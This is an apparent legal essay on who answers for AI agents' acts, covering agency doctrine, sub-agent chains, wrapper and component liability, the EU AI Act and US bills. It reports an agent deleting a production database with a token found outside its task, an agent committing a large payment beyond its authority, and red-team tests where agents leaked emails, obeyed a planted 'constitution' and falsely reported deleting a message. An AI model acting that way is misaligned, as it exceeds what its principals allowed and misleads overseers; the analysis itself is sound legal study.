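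The affiliates' freedom to choose their software is some evidence of independence, but the rest of the arrangement could easily outweigh it. The company would look much like Dish if it wrote the text that affiliates paste into their AI agents' instructions, let the software enter orders in the company's own system and could cut off an affiliate's login the same day. It would look more like Royal if the affiliates advertised a dozen brands and the company paid them only for the customers they sent.

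The company's knowledge could be harder to prove when an affiliate uses an AI agent. Easterbrook attributed the retailers' knowledge to Dish, because the retailers knew they were making millions of calls to win it customers. An affiliate may not know whom its AI agent has phoned, in which case there is no knowledge to attribute. But the trial judge in Krakauer's case treated Dish's failure to check as wilful ignorance, and a company can easily check an agent's calls if it has the call logs.

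Easterbrook also treated Dish and its order-entry retailers as a single seller under a separate federal telemarketing rule, so a request to one of them to stop calling applied to all of them. If the solar company's affiliates were its agents, their 300 AI agents would need to check a shared list before dialling.

The Royal case suggests that inspecting its affiliates' AI agents is less risky for the company than a cautious lawyer might fear. Supervision is evidence of control, but Royal trained All American's staff, approved scripts and sent its president to the call centre about a dozen times, and it still won. The company would take a much bigger risk by ignoring complaints while it kept the sales.

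### A union and its shop stewards

In the 1972 English case *Heaton's Transport (St Helen's) Ltd v Transport and General Workers' Union*, shop stewards, the union's unpaid workplace representatives, had organised dockers to refuse to handle certain firms' container lorries. A court ordered the union to end this "blacking". The union's officials advised the stewards to obey, but the stewards rejected the advice, and the court still fined the union.

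The Court of Appeal cancelled the £55,000 in fines. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, Lord Denning found that the stewards had acted for their own work groups, whose mass meetings had overwhelmingly backed them. The union's rule book gave stewards no authority to take industrial action.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. In a passage quoted in Commercial Motor's *Management matters*, the judges said that authority can come from custom and practice if the rules don't exclude it. They also found that the union had not done all it could be expected to do to stop the stewards.

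Denning's view would make a union almost immune, because it could rely on its stewards to bargain for it and disown them whenever a court intervened. His view has some appeal, since the stewards were defying the union's leaders. But the union was already under a court order, so the judges could fairly expect more of it than of an organisation hearing about a problem for the first time.

Custom could create authority to use AI agents too. If a union's branches have used them for a year to send employers mass complaints, and head office has never objected, it will struggle to argue that a branch had no authority to do so. Advice may also not be enough when the organisation can do more. In the invented polling-date case, the party could cancel a volunteer's access to the voter list, which would be far more effective than an email recommending different software.

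### Movements and the First Amendment

A protest movement may lack the rules and officers that a union has, and in the United States the First Amendment's protection of free speech and peaceful assembly restricts lawsuits against it. The leading case, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, arose from a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. Some people had used violence to support it, and a state court held the participants liable for the merchants' losses.

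The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1982. Judge Don Willett summarises its reasoning in his dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026). A participant can be liable for his own unlawful conduct, for speech that meets the strict test for incitement, or for another person's wrong if he "authorized, directed, or ratified specific tortious activity". Belonging to a group with some violent members is not enough. Even Charles Evers, who led the boycott and used threatening language in speeches, was not liable, because nobody had proved such a connection to the violence.

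Without this rule, joining a lawful cause would become financially dangerous as soon as any other supporter broke the law. Opponents could also ruin a movement by suing its members for the acts of a few.

A case about a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in July 2016 is now testing the rule. Someone threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit a police officer, John Ford, in the face. He lost teeth, suffered a concussion and eventually left the police. Nobody has identified the thrower. Ford sued DeRay Mckesson, a prominent Black Lives Matter activist who was at the protest.

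The courts dismissed Ford's claim that Mckesson was vicariously liable, but let him argue that Mckesson negligently led the crowd onto a highway when a violent clash with police was foreseeable. This is a claim of direct liability, so Ford doesn't need to show any relationship between Mckesson and the thrower. In 2022 the Louisiana Supreme Court confirmed that state law recognises a duty "not to negligently precipitate the crime of a third party".

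A trial judge rejected the claim in 2024, after both sides had gathered evidence. In March, Judge Jones (2026) revived it in *Ford v. McKesson* and sent it to a jury. Ford had testified that he saw Mckesson ordering people to block traffic. Mckesson had also relied on his "leadership" of the protesters in a later lawsuit against the city. In July the full appeals court voted ten to six not to rehear the case.

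Willett objected that local people had organised the protest and only invited Mckesson, and that the thrower may not have been a protester. He also relied on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that carelessness is not enough to punish someone for making threats. Judge James Ho answered that the First Amendment "protects protest, not trespass", and that this applies to any cause whose supporters unlawfully block a road.

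Willett's position is more faithful to the 1982 decision, in which the Supreme Court required a connection to the specific wrong. Ho is right that leading people onto a highway can be unlawful, and a driver who crashed while avoiding the crowd would have a good claim against whoever led it there. But a person who sends people into a road hasn't told any of them to throw a rock.

### A cause whose supporters each run an AI agent

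Suppose an environmental group asks its supporters to complain to a water company, and 5,000 of them have their own AI agents do it. One agent finds an engineer's home number and rings it all night.

The group might be liable for what it told people to do, but not for the shared cause alone. If it had published instructions for supporters to copy into their AI agents, including "keep calling engineers at home until they answer", the engineer could argue that it had directed the calls. An AI agent will often carry out such instructions without any further human decision, whereas someone who hears a speech still has to decide whether to act on it. If the group had suggested one polite letter and a single supporter had added the calls, the engineer's complaint would be against that supporter.

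The negligence theory in Ford's case would be much harder on the group. Even if each AI agent had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 would do so would be over 99%. Some harm would be foreseeable in any campaign that large, so an organiser could avoid the risk of a lawsuit only by keeping the campaign small. A fairer negligence claim would depend on a specific careless act by the group, such as publishing a list of phone numbers without checking whether any were private.

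If the group learned of the night calls and praised them, it might have ratified them. Silence is weaker evidence against a movement than it was against Dish, because Dish could control its retailers and earned money from their calls.

### Looseness by design

Freedom of association is a much better reason to protect the environmental group than to protect the solar company. The company's affiliates work for commission, and making the company pay for their illegal calls doesn't stop anyone from joining a cause. An organiser who faced the same liability for every supporter might give up organising, and people with unpopular opinions would probably suffer most.

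AI agents also make it easier for an organisation to rely on loosely affiliated people. Until recently, an organisation that wanted 5,000 people to make calls every day usually had to pay or supervise them, which created evidence that it controlled them. Now it can publish a page of instructions for strangers' AI agents to follow. A business could exploit this by paying for its customers' agents, writing their instructions and presenting the result as a spontaneous public campaign against a rival.

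Under the Dish decisions, a court can deal well with such a business by asking who paid for the software, who wrote its instructions and who could switch it off. UK fraud law also covers "associated persons", not just employees. The court's questions would rarely harm a real movement, because its organisers mostly persuade people and control very little. A movement that ran the AI agents on its own servers would be in a different position, because it would be making the calls itself.

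## Sub-agents and chains of delegation

Dish had contracts with the retailers that sold for it. Many organisations have no direct contract with whoever acts for them, because the firm they hired has hired somebody else. AI agents can lengthen these chains of delegation, sometimes by delegating mid-task without asking anyone. The rules for human agents who delegate can settle many of these cases if someone recorded who delegated what to whom.

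### When an agent may appoint another

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority. Principals seldom state this authority explicitly, so courts often have to infer it. Under India's Contract Act of 1872, which codified the common-law rule, an agent who has undertaken to do a job personally may still delegate it if the custom of the trade allows this or the nature of the job requires it, according to LawWire's *Sub-agents (Section 190 – 195)*. For example, someone who asks a removal firm to send a piano to Sydney must expect another company to ship it.

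Under the Income Tax Department's *Representation of principal by sub-agent properly appointed*, a properly appointed sub-agent's acts bind the first principal as if the principal had appointed the sub-agent directly. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. Suppose a landlord's letting agency is allowed to use freelancers, and one of them signs up a tenant at the agreed rent. The landlord is bound by the tenancy, but if the freelancer loses the keys, the landlord can claim from the agency. Outsiders may not be able to claim from the agency, since under the California Civil Code's *Section 2351 sub agent lawfully appointed*, the original agent is not responsible to them for a lawfully appointed sub-agent.

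If the agency had no authority to delegate, however, it is treated as the freelancer's principal and is responsible for him to both the landlord and outsiders, according to LawX's *Section 193 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*. The landlord is not responsible for him.

Sometimes an agent's task is to find another agent for the principal. In an example from Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011), Naomi's favourite Alaskan guide, Yoram, is unavailable, so she asks him to hire someone comparable. He proposes Dennis, she approves, and Yoram hires him. Dennis is now Naomi's own agent. Yoram might have to answer for choosing carelessly, but not for how Dennis guides. In an example from LawX's *Section 194 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a client tells his solicitor to employ an auctioneer, and the auctioneer the solicitor chooses is likewise the client's own agent.

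### The contractor's contractors

Shyriaa Henderson stopped repaying her student loans, and five debt collection companies started calling her. She said that from 2009 they called every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had never given in connection with the loans. USA Funds, which owned the loans, had hired Navient to manage them, and Navient had hired the collectors. USA Funds had no contract or daily dealings with the collectors. It was the only defendant left, because the trial court had no jurisdiction over Navient and several collectors whom Henderson had also sued.

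In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to reverse a trial judge who had ruled for USA Funds without a trial. The alleged offence combined two practices that are lawful separately. Collectors may look up phone numbers that a debtor hasn't given them, which the industry calls skip tracing, and they may use automatic diallers, but they may not autodial a mobile number without the debtor's consent.

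The majority held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls. USA Funds might have known what the collectors were doing and kept the money they brought in, or known enough to make a reasonable person investigate and kept the money without investigating. Its audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had found collectors calling numbers that borrowers hadn't agreed to. USA Funds recommended "corrective action", but Navient went on using the same collectors and USA Funds did not object, though it had told Navient to get rid of collectors who performed badly. The majority suspected that USA Funds had set up the chain so that it wouldn't know about the calls.

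Two earlier cases help show the limits of this reasoning. In *Kristensen*, a firm sent texts with a link to payday lenders' website but didn't say whom it was acting for. The lenders couldn't ratify the texts, because a principal can only ratify the act of someone who is its agent or claims to be. The collectors in *Henderson*, by contrast, told borrowers they were calling about a loan owned by USA Funds. In *Hodgin*, makers of home security systems investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and ended the offenders' contracts, which USA Funds failed to do.

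Judge Bybee dissented. He pointed out that federal rules require lenders to use skip tracing in some cases, and that the audits may have found nothing worse than wrong numbers. He also noted that USA Funds had reported problems to Navient, which sometimes withheld payment from collectors or suspended them. He thought the majority had in effect created strict liability for any company that knows its industry breaks the law. The judges were similarly divided when USA Funds asked for a rehearing, according to Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit*.

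Bybee seems right that the evidence of actual knowledge was thin. The majority is more convincing on wilful ignorance, since USA Funds followed the collectors' results closely enough to have weak collectors replaced but had no procedure for checking how they dialled. USA Funds' own audits became the evidence against it, which is awkward because a company could conclude that it is safer not to audit. Under the majority's approach, however, refusing to look can also count against a company.

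### How an AI agent passes work on

An AI agent that starts sub-agents coordinates their work. It writes an instruction for each part of the task, sends it to a sub-agent and uses the result in the next step.

Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, describes coordinators that pass work to specialist AI sub-agents built by different companies. OpenAI and Google both supply software for connecting coordinators to sub-agents. A coordinator can pick a sub-agent while the task is running, so when the user makes her request, she may not know which companies will be involved. The legal position depends mainly on where the sub-agent comes from.

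Suppose a travel company's AI assistant starts 20 copies of itself to compare fares. In law, nobody has delegated anything, because the Restatement defines a sub-agent as a "person". The copies are the company's software, like the original, so dividing the work among them doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility for any harm. Dividing the work could even help prove the company was careless, if it had tested only one assistant on its own before letting 20 work together.

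Suppose the assistant sends hotel bookings to an AI agent that a booking firm runs on its own servers. The chain now includes a second company, which can agree to act for somebody and can commit a legal wrong. If the firm has agreed to book for the travel company's customers under the travel company's instructions, it looks like a sub-agent. Its bookings bind a customer who agreed to this arrangement, and the travel company answers to her for the firm's mistakes. If the firm only sells rooms, it is a supplier. If the customer chose the firm from a menu and accepted its terms, it may well be her own agent, as Dennis was Naomi's. The travel company would then answer at most for listing a bad firm.

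The hardest case is an AI agent that the assistant encounters on an open network. Say the agent offers cheap visas, and the assistant gives it the customer's passport details. Few customers have agreed to that. Under the Indian rule, a customer who hasn't agreed wouldn't be responsible for that agent's acts, but whoever appointed it would be. Here the assistant appointed it, and the assistant is software, so a court would have to look for a person or company behind the assistant. The obvious candidate is the travel company, because it put into service an assistant that could give passport details to unknown agents.

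Many AI agents on a network aren't delegates. An airline's AI agent that quotes a fare to a customer's assistant acts for the airline, so the customer doesn't answer for its false statements, just as they wouldn't answer for a human ticket clerk's.

### Do these chains break the law's doctrines?

Srinivasan argues that three doctrines fail when one company's AI agent hands work to a second company's, which calls a third's, and their interaction causes harm. She starts from the fact that no human chose that combination. This is less new than it sounds, because a homeowner who hires a builder often doesn't choose the electrician, and the rules on sub-agents exist for such cases.

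Srinivasan begins with product liability. US law distinguishes the makers of component parts from the company that assembles the finished product. She argues that this distinction assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, so a court would struggle to call the coordinator's developer the assembler of parts it never specified. Her objection is strongest on an open network. If the developer offers a fixed list of partners, it has picked the parts and left only the final selection to the software. Even on an open network, a victim could argue that the coordinator was defective before it dealt with any partner, because its way of choosing partners would let it give, say, a passport to any stranger.

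Her argument about agency law is weaker, because employers are liable even for wrongs they never authorised. She says that *respondeat superior* requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when AI agents delegate across companies. The real obstacle is that software has no liability to pass on, however many AI agents are involved.

Actual authority depends on what the principal wanted. One reply to Srinivasan is that a user consents to delegation by switching the feature on. Kleinberger explains that courts judge consent by how a reasonable person would understand someone's outward conduct. He gives the example of Henry II, who asked if no one would rid him of a troublesome cleric. Four barons then killed Thomas Becket, and Kleinberger thinks they acted as the king's agents even if Henry never meant them to. A user who turns on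 a setting called "let my assistant use other agents" has expressed consent much more clearly than Henry did.

The reply is weaker if the setting was on by default or had a vague name such as "enhanced mode". Consent to delegation also doesn't cover everything a delegate might do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to arrange access but not to promise a large payment. A sub-agent would have had no authority to make that promise either, because an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

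Srinivasan also objects that California's AB 316, which stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using its autonomy as a defence, doesn't specify which of several companies loses that defence. Under the wording she quotes, all of them seem to lose it.

She is most persuasive on joint wrongdoing. Courts can hold several careless companies liable for one harm, but the victim usually has to show what each contributed. If nobody recorded the instructions and data that passed between the AI agents, the victim may be unable to show which of them caused the harm, and the court has no basis for dividing the fault. The victim then loses for lack of evidence, even though the doctrine still applies.

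### Two weeks of trying to break AI agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows some of what goes wrong when AI agents deal with strangers and with each other. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a shared chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

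In this study, an AI agent called Ash disclosed the senders and subjects of the 124 emails mentioned earlier, and then the full text of nine of them. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

In the experiment most relevant to chains of delegation, a researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to talk other AI agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash shared the link with another AI agent without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

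In another test, a researcher who didn't own Ash or a second AI agent, Flux, told them to answer each other's messages. The agents did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) at their owner's expense, and began designing a protocol for working together.

Contact between AI agents sometimes made them safer. A researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira did. When they later discussed the request in a shared channel, Doug warned that it looked like an attempt at manipulation, and Mira promised to refuse such requests. But agreement between two agents is poor evidence if both relied on the same source. In a different test, both correctly rejected an email from someone claiming to be their owner, though each confirmed the decision by asking the account that the email said had been stolen.

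Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, so they didn't estimate their frequency. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling features that would have let the agents act alone were often broken. The study therefore provides little evidence about long chains of agents that run without people.

The paper leaves open who should answer for such incidents. The rules on authority at least partly answer this in the constitution case. Ash's owner never agreed to follow the researcher's document, so the researcher had no authority from him. In a real attack, the person who planted the rules would be directly liable for the harm he intended. The owner could be liable to people outside the experiment for his own carelessness, since he had given Ash wide powers and put it where strangers could talk to it.

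### What a court needs from each handoff

Srinivasan would require a log entry whenever one AI agent passes work to another. The entry would record the agent, its developer, its instructions and its output. Yao also treats the log as the main evidence, because it can show where an agent departed from the task the user authorised. The log would need a few more details to apply the rules on delegation and ratification.

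| Record | What it helps a court to decide |
|---|---|
| Which AI agents took part, and which company built and ran each | Whether another company could be a sub-agent or a defendant |
| The setting or contract that allowed the handoff | Whether the principal agreed to delegation |
| The exact instructions and data that the sub-agent received | Where the work went beyond what the principal allowed |
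| The result, and what the next AI agent did with it | Whose step caused the harm |
| The name in which the sub-agent dealt with outsiders | Whether the principal could have ratified the act |
| Warnings and complaints, and who opened them | Whether someone knew, or avoided finding out |

The surrounding system should write this record, because an AI agent's own account may be wrong. In one *Agents of Chaos* experiment, an agent named Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email. It had actually wiped its local email set-up, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

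Some of the necessary technology exists. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how AI agents connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardises how they communicate with each other. OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published conventions for recording AI agents' actions, tool calls and decision points along a chain. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorised it to act. For instance, a log might prove that the visa seller's AI agent presented a valid password without identifying the agent's owner.

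Governments have begun to work on this. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include identity and authentication. One of its papers discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to systems with several AI agents. According to Srinivasan, Singapore's framework of January 2026 was the first from a government to deal specifically with agentic AI. She takes it as a sign that regulators are paying attention, but says there is still no legal duty to use the tracing technology.

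A duty to keep logs would create privacy risks. A full log of a travel booking would contain the passport details that the customer wanted to protect, so the law would also need to limit who can read it and for how long. But a company is not necessarily safer without logs. Srinivasan observes that a company may not know which AI agents worked on its behalf. After *Henderson*, a US court could hold that ignorance against a company that had good reason to investigate but kept the benefits without doing so.

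### The polling-date case

In the invented case, a voter who wants to know where the wrong polling date came from has to work backwards. The phone company's records would probably lead to the start-up, and the start-up's customer records to the volunteer. If the start-up logged each handoff, the log would show which sub-agent wrote the text and what instructions it had received.

Responsibility depends heavily on the coordinator's instructions. If the coordinator passed on the correct date and the sub-agent wrote a different one, the voter would look at the lab's model and at why the start-up hadn't checked the messages. If the coordinator told each sub-agent to look up the date, and one took it from a page about an earlier election, the start-up's design is the more likely cause. If the sub-agent got the wrong date from an AI agent run by an election-data company, that company would become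 another defendant, and the court would want to know who had chosen it.

The log could also help the voter hold the party responsible. So far, the party has had no wrong to answer for because the volunteer was careful, but the start-up is a company, so it can commit a wrong of its own. If it was careless and counts as the volunteer's sub-agent, the party could have to answer for that carelessness. Under the Indian rule, the party would be responsible for the start-up if the volunteer had authority to bring it in, perhaps because campaign volunteers customarily use such services. If the party had forbidden outside tools, the volunteer would answer for the start-up and the party would not.

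The voter would find it hard to show that the start-up was a sub-agent, because a company that only sells software has not agreed to act for the buyer's party or take its orders. The voter would have a better argument if the start-up had run the mailing itself on the volunteer's instructions.

*Henderson* offers another way to hold the party liable. The texts went out in the party's name, so the problem that defeated the claim in *Kristensen* doesn't arise. A week before the mailing, voters might have complained to the party that the same assistant was sending them to the wrong polling stations. If the party had forwarded the complaints to the start-up and kept collecting the names of new supporters from the replies, it would be in much the same position as USA Funds.

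## Applications built on someone else's model

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for managing bookings and payments. Four companies were involved. PocketOS had given the agent a task in Cursor, an application for writing and running code. Cursor was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway stored the data.

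### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the AI agent was doing routine work on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to tell Railway to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

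On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access to everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the company's side, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. He concedes, though, that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Someone who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion ordered directly by software took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that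 both now have the 48-hour delay.

| Company | What it controlled | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model and its training | A model that reliably asks before deleting anything |
| Cursor | The application's instructions and its checks on commands | Holding the command until a human approved it |
| PocketOS | The task, its own project rules, the file containing the token | Storing the token elsewhere; keeping a separate backup |
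| Railway | What each token could do and how deletion worked | A narrower token; a delay before deletion |

Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reads Railway's post as accepting some of the blame. Crane blamed his own company less, though he had left the token where the agent could find it. He says he would never have stored it there if he had known what the token could do.

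Because Railway recovered the data, the lasting harm was mostly lost time, both for PocketOS and for rental firms that had probably never heard of Railway.

### What a wrapper changes and what stays with the lab

Cursor is a wrapper, an application built on someone else's model. Its maker decides what standing instructions the model receives, which tools it can call, what those tools may do without approval and what the application remembers between sessions. These choices largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. The same model that might spoil a dinner by guessing wrongly in a recipe app can delete a company's records if it has a command line and an access token.

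The maker of an application doesn't control how the model responds to instructions. The lab's training shapes whether the model refuses a dangerous request, follows a rule it was given 20 steps earlier, or stops to ask when something looks odd. The lab also decides when to update or retire a model. An application that worked well with one version may behave differently with the next, so its maker has to test it again.

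A model usually follows written instructions, but code enforces permissions whatever the model does, and this difference matters for liability. According to Crane, Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules both prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. When he asked the AI agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the model acted, because the model wrote it afterwards. But it does suggest that the model had received the rules, and that they were the only safeguard between the token and the database. A wrapper maker that relies on instructions alone depends on how well another company has trained the model to follow them.

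### Makers of parts and makers of products

US product liability law already has rules for a product that one company assembles from another's parts. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration makes the product defective.

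If a company sells screws to a chair maker and a screw snaps because the steel is bad, the screw company is liable. If the chair collapses because it has too few screws, only the chair maker is liable, unless the screw company's engineers helped design the chair.

In California, the maker of a finished product can't escape liability by tracing the defect to a part that somebody else supplied, as Malloy (2013) explains in *Looking for component-part liability in defective products*. If courts treat AI applications as products, a company that builds an application on someone else's model will therefore answer for flaws in the model as well as in its own work.

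It is harder to say when a general-purpose model is itself defective. An engineer can test whether a screw holds its rated load, but a model that gets one date in 2,000 wrong is fine for drafting party invitations and dangerous for scheduling chemotherapy. A lab can fairly reply that it never promised a model fit for hospitals. That reply is less convincing when the flaw, such as a tendency to ignore an explicit ban on deleting files, would matter in nearly any application.

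### Google and the Character.AI chatbot

The best-known attempt to use this doctrine against a supplier of AI technology is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, the company's founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later rehired them and licensed the start-up's technology.

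In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about ideas the chatbot expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI systems.

Google argued that it had not made the app. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia claimed that Google had contributed staff, money and technology and had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong.

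At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true. No jury tested them, because in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The ruling shows that a component claim against a technology supplier can survive an early challenge. It gives little guidance on an ordinary lab that sells access to its model through a website and has never met the start-up using it. A lab that sends engineers to build a customer's application, or trains a special version of its model for the customer, is much closer to what Garcia alleged about Google.

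### Workday and the employers it serves

A supplier can also be liable because of the work its customers delegate to it, even if its product has no defect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of the employers turned him down, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

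US discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its customers had allegedly handed it the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants wouldn't be an agent, because the employer still makes the decisions. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed other rejected applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. That ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does.

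Lin's reasoning probably covers the company that builds an application but not the lab that supplies the model. Employers entrusted the screening to Workday, and a lab whose model ran inside Workday's software would not have agreed to screen applicants for them. The reasoning also depends on statutes that mention agents, so it may not extend to ordinary negligence claims.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

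California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor couldn't defend itself by saying that the model deleted the volume on its own.

AB 316 mostly stops defendants from blaming the software, so it removes fewer defenses than it seems to. A defendant may still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Cursor, for example, could argue that Railway's token was far too powerful and that PocketOS had failed to secure it. The law also doesn't create a new ground for suing anyone or determine which of several defendants should pay.

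### When a European customer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that builds an application on someone else's model is normally the provider of that application. The lab that developed the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, such as giving technical documentation to companies that build on it.

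Article 25 deals with companies further along the chain that change a finished system. It concerns high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies one, and the system is still high-risk afterwards;
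- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a supermarket buys a general office chatbot and has it rank job applicants. The supermarket is now the provider of a hiring system and must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate and share the information the supermarket needs.

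The maker is free of even this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A lab or wrapper maker therefore has good reason to put such a ban in its terms, whether or not it expects customers to obey. If the supermarket ignored the ban, it would have a manufacturer's duties without knowing the system as its manufacturer does. That may well be the right outcome, though a small firm could easily break the ban without realising.

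These duties were to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Regulators enforce the AI Act mainly with fines. Someone who wants compensation has to use other law.

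### Europe's new product liability rules

The main candidate for assigning liability is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The directive treats software as a product, whether it is supplied on a disc or runs on a remote server, so it covers applications and models that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 leaves out.

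The victim can sue the maker of the finished product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's maker had agreed to its integration. A component can be software or a digital service that the product needs to work. Component makers have a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from its maker. A lab could use this defence if its model was sound but the application's developer was reckless in choosing the model's tools.

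Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in parts the changes didn't affect.

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that its product was safe when sold. Under the directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within the manufacturer's control. A lab that keeps changing a model on its own servers therefore stays responsible for it much longer than a manufacturer of ordinary goods does.

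To help victims prove their case, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work, so PocketOS and the rental firms could not claim.

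### Two American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law, although the Trump administration has presented liability as its main tool for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays, because the developer and the user both shape what a model does.

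U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it "exercised all possible care". Someone alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

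A deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it. Otherwise, if the deployer asks, the court must dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or can't be brought into court, the deployer is liable in its place and may try to recover the money later.

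The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, so Cursor would be a developer of its application just as Anthropic is of its model. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A lab that advertises its model for almost everything will struggle to show that it didn't anticipate a particular use. If the lab names no intended use, the court infers one from how the lab markets and distributes the model.

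The bill counts financial loss as harm, so the rental firms could have sued over what they lost that Saturday. It also bans contract terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability for such harm. Those terms are common in software contracts, and in practice they may protect suppliers better than any legal doctrine.

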